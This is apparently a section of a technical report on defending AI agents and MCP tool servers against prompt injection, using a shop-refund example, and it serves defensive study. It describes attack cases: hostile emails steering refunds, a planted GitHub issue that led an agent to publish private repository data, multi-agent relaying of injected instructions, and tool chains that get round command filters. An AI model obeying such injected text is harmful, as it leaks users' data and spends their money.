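A value can be on the permitted list and still be wrong. Suppose staff have approved refunds on orders 1182 and 1190, and a hostile email about order 1182 causes the agent to refund order 1190. The call passes the check because both order numbers are on the list. To catch it, the host has to detect that the email influenced the agent's choice.

An agent's host can use information-flow tracking to record where data came from and who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and which people or services may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only readers permitted for both may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and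 B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code in the host applies two rules:

- A call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- Data may go to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Under the second rule, the host blocks any credit note that contains the customer's new address, because the invoice developer isn't a permitted reader of the complaint.

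The first rule causes trouble in a simple agent. Once the model has read the complaint, its whole context counts as untrusted, and so does everything it writes afterwards. The host would then block even the correct $40 refund. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the main model:

1. The staff member instructs the agent to refund $40 on order 1182. The instruction is trusted.
2. The agent fetches the complaint. The host stores the text in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name.
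3. If the agent needs a summary of the complaint, a second, *quarantined* model produces it. This model has no tools, so hidden instructions can spoil the summary but can't trigger a call. The summary goes into another variable.
4. The main model requests `refund_order` with 1182 and 40.00. Nothing untrusted has entered its context, so the host allows the call.

The agent can also read a variable's contents, but this makes the agent's context untrusted. When the next step depends on the email, the quarantined model can be limited to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker may still control that answer, but can't fit new instructions into it.

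CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) fixes the plan at the start. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. In the shop, the program would fetch the email, have a quarantined model draft a reply, refund 40.00 on order 1182 and send the reply. The host runs the program, records which data each value depends on, and checks a policy at every tool call. The email can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

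A fixed plan doesn't by itself protect the values it uses. If the staff member had written "refund whatever the customer is owed", the program would use the amount the quarantined model extracted from the email. The plan would run exactly as written and pay $60. Only the policy check can catch this, by refusing an amount that depends on the email.

### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The result depends on good labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that some attack in the benchmark used, but an operator has to guess where attacks will come from.

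The agents also completed fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, by 8 percentage points (50% against 42%, averaged over the four settings). An operator who currently has no defence would compare that 50% with the 84% completed without one.

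Some of this loss comes from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. A better model won't recover the rest. The policy deliberately blocks many banking tasks because they ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works.

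Later tests of CaMeL show a similar pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on five models. With either defence, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for one of the models without a defence. When there was no attack, the defended agents completed 26% to 67% of tasks, depending on the model and the defence. CaMeL is also slow, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its model writes whole programs where other agents write a single tool call. *Flowsh* (2026), which extends information-flow tracking to shell commands, increased running time by 25% on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

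Instead of blocking a call, a host can ask the user to approve it, and the labels spare the user from having to approve every call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that takes the labels into account when it plans. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals over the whole set, compared with 75.7% and about 37 for FIDES. Fewer prompts should help, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention, but a person still has to decide the hardest cases.

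Labels also miss some flows. FIDES restricts what the agent copies from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the shop requests a credit note only after accepting a complaint, the invoice developer can infer from the request that the shop accepted one. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with NeuroTaint, a tool that reconstructs data flows after a run, on 400 scenarios. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522, where 1 means no missed flows and no false alarms. However, the scenarios came from NeuroTaint's own developers, and NeuroTaint can't stop a payment because it works after the run.

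Labels can get lost between agents too. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies on individual calls. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent passed the summary, with the instruction in it, to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as a request from its user and sent the email. They propose passing instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the proposed fix.

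A newer design makes the labels more specific by deciding which source may fill each argument. In an example from *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report them in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the report's contents, but the repository's name has to come from the user's request. In the shop, the complaint could supply wording for the reply but never an order number or an amount. When Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-relevant events from existing benchmarks, their checker accepted none that it should have refused. They haven't yet tested it against live attacks.

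### What the host knows about a tool

All of these controls depend on the host knowing what a tool does. The rule for `refund_order` works only if the tool refunds the order named in the call. The host has only the provider's description of the tool and usually can't inspect the code on the provider's machine. If the invoice server's `format_credit_note` also sends a copy of each note to a marketing company, the call and the reply may not reveal it. FIDES also depends on the provider's description, because Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted.

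Even honest tool descriptions are hard for a host to base its checks on. Yan had a language model sort tools into categories such as "spends money" and "deletes something" from the providers' descriptions, and compared the results with three people's judgements of 120 tools. A rule that banned a category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, but a malicious provider could write one that was, or change a description after the user has approved the tool.

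MCP's annotations are meant to give the host something more structured. There are four yes-or-no hints, and if the provider leaves one out, the host should assume the more dangerous answer:

| Hint | Question | Assumed if missing | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it delete or overwrite things? | Yes | Show a warning |
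| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Treat the results as untrusted |

MCP's developers disagreed about whether such hints are useful, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, accepted that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked what a host should do with a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

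The argument for keeping annotations is that hosts trust some servers more than others. A company that runs its own tool servers can reasonably act on their annotations, and a wrong display title does little harm whoever wrote it. The specification's rule on untrusted annotations was a compromise between keeping and dropping them, and it lets each host decide how much to rely on them.

Hosmer's rule seems right for any hint that would relax a check. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files with it, so a host that skips the approval prompt because of that hint lets the attacker turn off the check. The rule seems too strict for warnings. If an unknown server marks its own tool as destructive, acting on that warning only adds one more prompt. Such warnings help when the provider is honest, although a malicious provider would leave them out.

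The post distinguishes between a hint and a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If the benefit depends on the statement being true, the host needs a contract, which some other mechanism has to enforce. For example, `openWorldHint: false` on the invoice tool is a hint that the tool contacts nobody else. If the shop runs the invoice server in a sandbox with no network access, the tool can't contact anyone, whatever its annotation.

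Even accurate annotations would not cover the risk of combining tools. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker who controls one email that such an agent reads may be able to steal the data, even if each tool does exactly what its provider says. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed annotations for sensitive and untrusted data so that hosts can spot the combination. That proposal was still a draft in the Model Context Protocol working group's 2026 charter, which also leaves open whether tool results should carry their own annotations. Such annotations could supply the labels FIDES needs, but a host would again have to decide whether to believe a server that labels its own output as trusted.

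## Checks on the tool provider's side

Tool providers, in turn, can't tell which hosts to trust. The payments company serves many merchants, and each chooses its own host. One merchant may use a support application with every control described above, while another may use a script with none of them. An attacker with a stolen token may not be using an agent at all. All three can send an identical `refund_order` call.

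A tool provider can't rely on what a host reports about itself. Every MCP request includes a field called `_meta`, where the client gives its protocol version and supported features and can add any other data. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that a client could use this field to claim that it belongs to an administrator and has already logged in. The field isn't signed, so a server that bases permissions on it lets callers choose their own permissions.

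The provider needs evidence that a host can't forge, such as a token from an authorization server, the provider's own records and, in some cases, an answer the user gives outside the host.

### Tokens, audiences and scopes

The Model Context Protocol requires a client that uses authorization to send its token with every HTTP request. The payments server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, was issued for use with that server, and has a scope that covers refunds. In the Agentic AI Foundation's description, the authorization server establishes who the user is and what they granted, and the tool server then validates the token and applies its own policy.

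The client has to name the tool server's address when it requests a token, so that the token has the right audience. Some authorization servers don't support this part of the request. The tool server then needs another way to verify that it is the intended recipient, and must reject the token if it has none.

These checks don't establish who is holding the token. Anyone who copies it from a log or a compromised host can use it until it expires, so the Model Context Protocol specification recommends short-lived tokens.

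Narrow scopes limit what someone who steals a token or a misled agent can do. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with low-risk read access and adding scopes only when a call needs them. However, if the server's first refusal doesn't list the required scopes, the protocol's fallback is for the client to request every scope the server advertises.

The same guidance lists a more basic mistake, treating the scopes in a token as sufficient without further checks on the server. For example, a "refunds" scope doesn't specify which orders the caller may refund.

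### Orders, amounts and repeated calls

The payments server also has to make an *object-level* permission check, which confirms that the caller has rights over the particular order. Without it, the shop's agent could use a valid token with the right scope to request a refund on another merchant's order. To catch this, the server can look up the order's owner in its own records and compare it with the merchant identified by the token.

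*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested a server-side permission check on a document store for three simulated departments, with 100 documents each. In 300 queries, a user from one department asked for another's material. Without the check, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden document, because the search ranked documents only by relevance. When the server compared the user's attributes with each document's, no query returned a forbidden document. The check also stopped all 90 prompt injections in the test, because it doesn't use the text of the prompt.

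The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, but the quality of the results depends on when the server applies it. If the server searches first and removes forbidden documents afterwards, other departments' documents can crowd out the ones the user may read. In a store of 100 text passages, this method found all the relevant passages within the top five results, but with 50,000 passages it found only 0.2% of the relevant ones. Databases that apply the permission filter during the search avoid this problem.

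For a refund, the server also needs to check the amount. The NSA recommends checking every argument against its expected format, range and context. The payments company can compare the amount with the customer's payment and the shop's daily cap, and can limit how often each account sends refunds.

Repeated calls need a separate check. A host that gets no reply may send the same refund again, and the NSA points out that MCP itself doesn't make repeated calls harmless. If the shop's host sends a $40 refund twice on a $60 order, the second fails because only $20 is left. But a $25 refund sent twice would go through both times, unless the host attaches a unique key to the refund and the server records which keys it has already processed.

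Some providers can check content too. GitHub, which hosts software projects, blocks calls to its tool server if they would put passwords or access keys into a public project. It doesn't need to know why the agent is making the call, because there is hardly ever a good reason to publish a working key.

### Asking the user outside the host

A server can ask for the user's confirmation through the host, but a compromised host can answer yes without asking the user. MCP's *step-up* flow instead gets the user's approval on the authorization server's page. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client then opens the page in the user's browser, and if the user approves, the authorization server issues a new token with the wider scope.

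The required scopes can depend on the arguments of the call. The payments company could allow ordinary refunds up to $50 and require a "large refunds" scope above that. The $60 refund requested in the hostile email would then send the staff member to an approval page.

However, this would work only once. The staff member would be approving a kind of operation rather than a specific $60 refund on order 1182. Clients are also supposed to keep their earlier scopes when they request new ones, so later calls could still use the permission for large refunds. If the agent can operate the user's browser, it may also be able to press the approve button itself.

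The payments company could instead send the order number and amount to the staff member's phone and hold the refund until they reply. The table compares this control with the others for four calls, all sent with the shop's valid token.

| Control | Approved $40 refund | $60 refund caused by the email | $600 refund on the $60 order | $60 refund on another merchant's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and audience | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
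| "Refunds" scope | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rights over the order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
| Amount the customer paid | Pass | Pass | Refuse | Not reached |
| Confirmation by phone | Staff member agrees | Staff member can refuse | Not reached | Not reached |

Only the phone message distinguishes the $40 refund from the $60 one, because no other control uses what the staff member knows. Frequent messages would probably wear people down, as a host's approval prompts do, so the company would do better to send them only for unusual or large refunds.

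### A proxy that skips consent

Some tool servers are *proxies*, which give hosts access to another company's service, such as an online calendar. MCP's guidance calls a proxy a "confused deputy" if it presents one fixed ID for all its clients. In the attack, the calendar company finds the user's old consent cookie and skips its consent page, and the attacker's client receives the login code.

To the calendar company, the attacker's request is identical to one from the user's own host, so no check it runs could tell them apart. The proxy has to obtain the consent itself because it does have separate IDs for the two clients.

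The guidance requires the proxy to:

- keep a record of which clients each user has approved, and check it before sending the user on to the other company;
- show a consent page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code;
- refuse any address that doesn't exactly match the one the client registered;
- tie each login to its approval with a random value that works once and expires quickly.

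If the proxy stores the random value in the browser before the user approves, an attacker can construct a request that bypasses the consent page.

### Passing a token on

The second failure the guidance describes is *token passthrough*. A tool server receives a token from a client, doesn't check that the token was issued for that server, and forwards it to the service behind the server. This saves the developer from managing a second set of credentials.

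In the shop's case, the payments server would accept a token meant for the ledger and pass it on. The host could then use that token to call the ledger directly, bypassing any rate limits and argument checks in the payments server. The ledger might also be built on the assumption that the payments server has already validated the token. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others. With passthrough, the ledger's logs may also attribute the call to the wrong party, which makes calls harder to audit.

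The required remedy is the audience check and a separate token for the service behind the tool server. This gives the tool server more responsibility. If the payments server's own token covers every merchant's orders, the ledger will accept a refund on any of them, so the payments server has to check the caller's rights over the order before using that token. Arceo and Narsing identify the same risk in agents that call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's.

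### State handles

Now that MCP has no sessions, servers issue identifiers called *state handles*. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client sends them back as ordinary tool arguments. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the model calls `create_basket`, receives a `basket_id`, and includes it in its next call to `add_item`. The protocol's maintainers consider this an advantage because the model can reason about handles and carry them from one tool to another.

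But a handle that the model can read is exposed to prompt injection. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that hostile text could make an agent reveal a handle or use one the attacker planted.

MCP's guidance therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each basket under both the handle and the user's identity, and taking that identity from the verified token. An attacker who steals a handle still has the wrong token, and a handle the attacker plants won't match the victim's token. If the server took the identity from a tool call's arguments, the attacker could supply the victim's identity. Random handles that expire are harder to guess, but randomness doesn't help if the attacker can read the handle in the conversation.

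This protection can't distinguish between agents or tasks that share an identity. All the shop's agents use one payments account, so if a hostile email gets the agent to use the handle for a different customer's refund, the server's check will pass because both handles belong to the shop. The shop would have to catch that mistake at the host, or give each agent or task its own identity.

Servers also need to protect the data from calls they interrupt. When a server pauses a call to ask a question, it can send its unfinished work to the client, which returns it with the answer. A compromised host could start a refund on the shop's own order, wait for the server to check who owns the order, and then change the order number in the data it returns. The server can prevent this by keeping the data instead of sending it, or by signing the data and verifying the signature when it comes back. Zavodchik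 and colleagues note that the specification tells developers to verify such data but doesn't prescribe a method.

A server has to check that the tool names in a call's header and body match, because a gateway may approve the call based on the header while the server runs the tool named in the body. Servers also need quotas, because the protocol's optional long-running tasks let a caller start a resource-intensive job and disconnect.

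The revision also removed some risks. Attackers can no longer hijack protocol sessions, because there are none, and servers can't interrupt users with prompts at arbitrary times. A careful developer may end up with a safer server than before, but replacing the old session ID with an unprotected handle recreates the same weakness.

### The GitHub case

Even a server that does all of this correctly can carry out an attacker's plan. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official tool server. GitHub stores projects in *repositories*, which can be public or private, and anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an *issue*. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, ran the attack on a demonstration account:

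1. The attacker opened an issue in the user's public repository, with instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the instructions and fetched information from the user's private repositories.
4. The agent put that information into a pull request, which is a proposed change, in the public repository. Anyone could read it there.

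The published information included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, running in a host that by default requires the user's approval before each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users turn off this requirement by choosing "Always Allow".

Every call was authorised. The user was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the token covered both. GitHub was also in a better position than the shop's mail server, because both the private read and the public write went through GitHub's server, whereas the mail server does not receive what the agent sends to the invoice server. But a user who wants to publish part of a private project produces the same two calls. The two cases differ in the user's instruction, which only the host had.

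Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing its server, and recommended a rule outside the server that limits an agent to one repository per session. The NSA put more weight on the blanket permission users gave the tools across public and private repositories.

Both explanations seem partly right. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped this attack, and GitHub's server would have enforced the limit. But someone who knows the task has to choose that limit, and a user who needs both repositories for one job would still be exposed. The server also can't easily apply the one-repository rule, because it has no record of where one task ends and the next begins.

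GitHub later added a filter that removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues before the agent receives them (GitHub, 2025). The filter is on by default, but it doesn't remove visible instructions. GitHub also added an optional *lockdown mode* for public repositories, which withholds text from the agent if its author isn't allowed to change the code. With lockdown on, an agent that tried to open the attacker's issue would get an error.

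Lockdown doesn't require information about the user's reason, because it keeps hostile text from the agent instead of judging the calls that follow. However, it also prevents the agent from handling bug reports from outsiders, a common reason to give it access to issues. The host has to request the mode, so a host that doesn't remains unprotected. The block on publishing access keys wouldn't have helped here because it doesn't cover salaries.

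Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own flaw. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026), when several people used versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of the server over HTTP, it kept the first user's credentials and ran everyone else's lockdown queries with them. A host that serves one person could share credentials this way without harm, but a provider has to separate its callers in the check itself as well as in the data.

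### Running the agent on the server

A provider that ran the whole agent would have the conversation and could see why the agent made each call. Arceo and Narsing argue for moving the agent's loop to the server, where a modified client can't skip steps or call tools in a forbidden order. The client then decides what to ask, and the server controls how the agent searches and uses tools.

Arceo and Narsing's experiment supports only part of that case. They tested the loop on the client and on the server, each with and without the permission check. The check stopped every leak in both positions, and both leaked without it. Moving the loop made no difference to security as long as the client wasn't compromised. They reply that a compromised client could call a search function that has no check, but they didn't test such a client, and this could happen only if the provider had left an unchecked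 route open. If the server checks every route to the documents, a hostile client gains no extra access wherever the loop runs.

Moving the loop to the server is more useful for rules that depend on the sequence of steps, such as FIDES's information-flow tracking, but it makes the agent slower. With the permission check on, the average response took 6.9 seconds with the loop on the server and 3.9 seconds with it on the client. At 25 simultaneous requests, the server version handled 2.6 queries a second and the client version 4.2.

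For the shop, this arrangement would mostly change who the host is. If the payments company ran the support agent, it would know about the $40 approval but would also receive the customers' emails. The mail and invoice servers would still belong to other companies, which would have no more reason to trust the payments company's agent than the shop's. The design fits a large organisation that runs one platform for its own departments, which is the setting Arceo and Narsing studied. They consider a loop on the client reasonable where all the users are trusted.

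### How well servers do in practice

Many providers lack even basic checks. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet on April 28, 2026. Of these, 687 advertised control over the system they ran on, for example by executing commands.

A reachable server may still refuse anonymous callers, so how it responds to them is more informative than whether it can be reached. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of the exposed servers in its data returned their full list of tools, and about 42% returned real data when called. Some of these servers, such as a weather service, are presumably public on purpose. Open access is harder to justify for the roughly 10% that exposed a sensitive system behind the server.

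The totals depend on how researchers find and count servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries and internet scans, and confirmed 640 live production servers in July 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) counted a server only if it answered MCP's opening handshake. MCP's July revision removed that handshake, so the same method would now miss servers that support only the new version.

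Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for flaws in the code of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Their program, SCAN-MCP, uses language models to propose ways of misusing the tools, then filters the proposals with ordinary code. It produced 27,123 reports, and the largest group concerned broken access control.

These are reports of possible flaws. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of them, from a sample of 100 servers, on an isolated machine and succeeded with 124. The program also missed flaws in the sample. When the researchers switched off its filters, they confirmed 44 more flaws but also got many more false alarms.

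Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* gives a lower estimate: 3.1% to 8.6% of more than 19,000 server repositories contain exploitable flaws. Part of the gap may come from what each team counts as a flaw. One of Zha and colleagues' examples is a terminal server that runs any command it receives, which is very dangerous if strangers can reach the server but may be the tool's purpose on a user's own machine.

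Nearly a third of the reports in *Agent Smith in Action* involved several tools on the same server. In one confirmed case, `execute_command` refused dangerous commands such as file deletion, and `write_file` only created files. An attacker could write the forbidden command into a script with `write_file` and run the script with `execute_command`, which checked only the text of the command it received. The researchers confirmed 19 such chains on nine of the 100 servers. When they tried the last tool of each chain alone, the attack failed all 19 times.

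In another chain, a browser tool opened an attacker's website, clicked its upload button and sent the site a private file from the machine running the server. The developers first considered the report outside their project's security scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handled uploads.

These servers can stop the attack without information about the user's reason, which GitHub would need. A server that must never delete files can run every command in a sandbox without permission to delete, which blocks deletion no matter which tool wrote the script.

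## Capability security applied to agents

Capability security designs whole systems to limit programs by withholding powers, as a sandbox that can't delete files does. Each program starts with no authority and can act only on the things it has references to.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves that whoever presents it may access the object it names. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had suggested the design in 1966, and M.I.T. had a partial version running on a PDP-1 computer. The section "Descriptor-Based Protection Systems" explains how hardware can make the ticket unforgeable. Every word of memory gets an extra bit, which is on if the word is a capability and off if it is ordinary data. One special instruction stores capabilities with the bit on, and every other instruction that writes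 to memory turns it off. So if a program works out the exact bits of a capability and writes them to memory, the hardware still treats them as ordinary data.

The word "capability" has looser uses in work on agents. It can refer to which tools a model may call, as in "capability gates", and in CaMeL it means tags on data values.

### Hardy's compiler

Most systems use *access control lists* instead. The system keeps a list of who may use each resource, and a program asks for the resource by name. Any program can name any resource, so the protection depends entirely on whose authority the system checks.

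*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff had given a compiler permission to write anywhere in its directory, SYSX, so that it could keep a file there of statistics about its own use. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file of their own to receive the compiler's debugging output, but one user named `(SYSX)BILL`. The compiler was allowed to write there, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

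Hardy found no simple fix. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse only BILL either, because SYSX contained other sensitive files and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose whether to act with its own permission or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions. The rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen ANDs and ORs when Hardy last wrote it down.

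Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep the two separate. The user chose the file, and Tymshare supplied the permission to write to it. With capabilities, the reference that identifies the file is also the permission to write to it. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it a capability for the debugging file. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file, so can't pass one to the compiler.

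The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its payments token covers refunds on every order, and the model picks an order by writing a number, which a hostile email can supply. In a capability design, the staff member's approval would create a reference that allows a refund of up to $40 on order 1182, and the agent would have no other way to request a refund. The email could mention order 1190, but the agent would have no reference that allows a refund on it.

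*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, contrary to a common belief. The belief comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource. An access list is a column and a program's capabilities are a row, so both record the same facts. But an access list has to name each program allowed to use the resource, and programs start and stop too often for that. In practice the lists name user accounts, and every program gets the full authority of the user who started it. Capabilities can belong to a single running program, such as a sub-agent that exists for one minute.

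Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, like the compiler's permission to write in SYSX. A program that uses capabilities has to select one for each action.

### Narrowing, revoking and confining

Suppose the shop's approval software has a reference that allows any refund from the payments account. If the software passes this reference to the agent, the agent can make any refund from that account. The software can instead create a small forwarding program that accepts only refunds of up to $40 on order 1182, and give the agent a reference to that program. Using an intermediate program to limit what the recipient can do is one form of *attenuation*, which *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) treats as a basic tool for combining programs that don't trust each other.

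Miller distinguishes *permission* from *authority*. The agent has permission only to send messages to the forwarder, but through it the agent has authority over $40 of the shop's money. An auditor has to read both the forwarder's code and the list of who holds which references to find out what the agent can cause. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier "proofs" that capabilities cannot support some basic policies were wrong because they considered only the references.

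Revocation is one such policy. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that if Doe lets Smith read some data and later wants to withdraw access, Doe can't disable Smith's copy of the capability, which could be stored anywhere. Doe can only destroy the data. Smith can also give copies to others without telling Doe, and Doe has no easy way to list who has one.

Miller and colleagues explain that a forwarder, a method dating from 1974, solves the first of these problems. Doe gives Smith a reference to a forwarder and keeps a separate control that switches it off. When Doe switches it off, Smith's reference stops working, and so do any copies Smith gave away. If the customer withdrew the complaint, the shop could do the same, and the agent and all its sub-agents would lose access to the refund at once.

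*Confinement* means keeping authority within a chosen group of programs. A 1984 argument was meant to show that capability systems can't do this. Suppose a computer has a secret level and a public level. A public program has a capability to write to public memory, and it stores that capability in the same memory. A secret program, which may read public memory, reads the capability and uses it to write secrets where public programs can read them.

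Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works wherever programs can send capabilities as freely as data. Most capability systems separate capabilities from data, as the extra memory bit does, and let a program pass a capability only to programs it already has a reference to. A group of programs with no references to the outside therefore can't leak authority or receive any.

The attack does work on systems where a capability is just a hard-to-guess string, because anyone who can send text can send the string. Access tokens on the internet are also strings. Miller describes networks as separate systems that enforce strict capability rules internally and exchange messages using cryptography, but machines that distrust each other cannot enforce some of those rules across the network.

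### A refund token that can only get narrower

The shop's refund request has to go to the payments company, which can't inspect a forwarder inside the shop's software. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token, called a *macaroon*, that carries its restrictions with it. Whoever holds a macaroon can add conditions to it without contacting the issuer, but can't remove any.

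The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can compute the right string without the key, and the string doesn't reveal the key.

Suppose the shop's staff approve refunds in a small approval service, separate from the host. The payments company creates a token that allows refunds from the shop's account and gives it to this service. To do so, the company chooses an identifier, `id`, and a secret key, `K`, which it shares with nobody, and computes the first signature, `s0`. When a staff member approves the $40, ordinary code in the approval service adds three conditions. Each step uses the previous signature as its key:

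```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 1182")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 40.00")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 15:10")
```

The approval service sends the host the identifier, the three conditions and `s3`. It keeps the earlier signatures to itself. When a refund request arrives with this token, the payments server does the following:

1. It finds `K` from the identifier and recomputes the chain, using the conditions written in the token.
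2. It compares the result with `s3` and refuses the request if they differ.
3. It tests every condition against the request and its own clock.

Now suppose an attacker takes over the host at 15:00 and tries to get more money out of the token:

| Request on order 1182 | Token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Unchanged | Paid |
| $60 | Unchanged | Refused, although the customer did pay $60 |
| $400 | Unchanged | Refused |
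| $400 | Amount condition changed to 400.00 | Refused, because the signatures no longer match |
| $400 | Amount condition deleted | Refused for the same reason |
| $400 | Second condition added, "amount <= 400.00" | Refused, because the first limit still applies |

To change the amount condition, the attacker would need `s1` as the key for a new `s2`. The host has only `s3`, and nobody can reverse HMAC to recover the earlier signatures.

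The $60 refund is the most useful case. The payments company's own records would allow it, and the company couldn't trust a host's statement that staff had approved only $40, because a compromised host can fake an approval. With a macaroon, the company doesn't have to trust the host, since adding a false condition can only reduce what the token can do.

This protection works only if the host has never held a wider token. If the payments company had issued the original token to the host, the attacker could ignore the narrow one and use `s0`. A host that narrows its own token still gets some protection against hostile email, because an email can influence the model but doesn't give its sender access to the host's memory. In the arrangement above, the shop has to protect the approval service instead, but that service is a small program that never reads customers' mail.

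Birgisson and colleagues also offer a way for the host to keep a long-lived token safely. A *third-party caveat* is a condition that another service has to confirm. Before the host gets its token, the approval service could add a caveat requiring its own agreement to each refund. The host then asks the approval service to confirm the refund on order 1182. Once a staff member has approved, the service returns a second macaroon with its own limits on the order, amount and time. The payments server requires both macaroons and checks the conditions in each, so an attacker who steals the long-lived token can't use it without the second macaroon.

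The payments company needs no earlier arrangement with the approval service, because the first macaroon contains an encrypted copy of the key for checking the second. Before sending them, the host ties the second to the first, for example by hashing their signatures together. Without this step, a dishonest service that received the second macaroon by mistake could reuse it with a macaroon of its own.

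### Why a repeated refund needs a record

A macaroon doesn't limit how often its holder can use it. The server checks only the token, the request and the time, so a request that passes once will pass again until the token expires at 15:10.

The order's balance prevents a second $40 refund, but an attacker could send two $30 refunds. The token allows both because each is below the $40 limit, and the order's balance covers the $60 total.

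To prevent this, the payments server has to record how much it has already refunded under each approval, and update that record in the same step as the payment. Every token that the approval service derives from the original has the same identifier, so the identifier can't show which approval a record belongs to. The service can add a unique approval number as a further condition, and the payments server can label the record with that number. A "use once" condition would need the same kind of record. The server can delete the record soon after the expiry time.

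Revoking a token can also require a record. Birgisson and colleagues suggest tokens that expire within seconds or minutes, conditions that require fresh confirmation, or a list of valid tokens on the server.

The issuer is also the only party that can verify a macaroon of this type, because verification requires `K`, and anyone with `K` can create tokens without limits. The shop's gateway could read the conditions but couldn't confirm that they were genuine. Public-key signatures avoid this problem but take longer to compute. On the researchers' test machine, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458.

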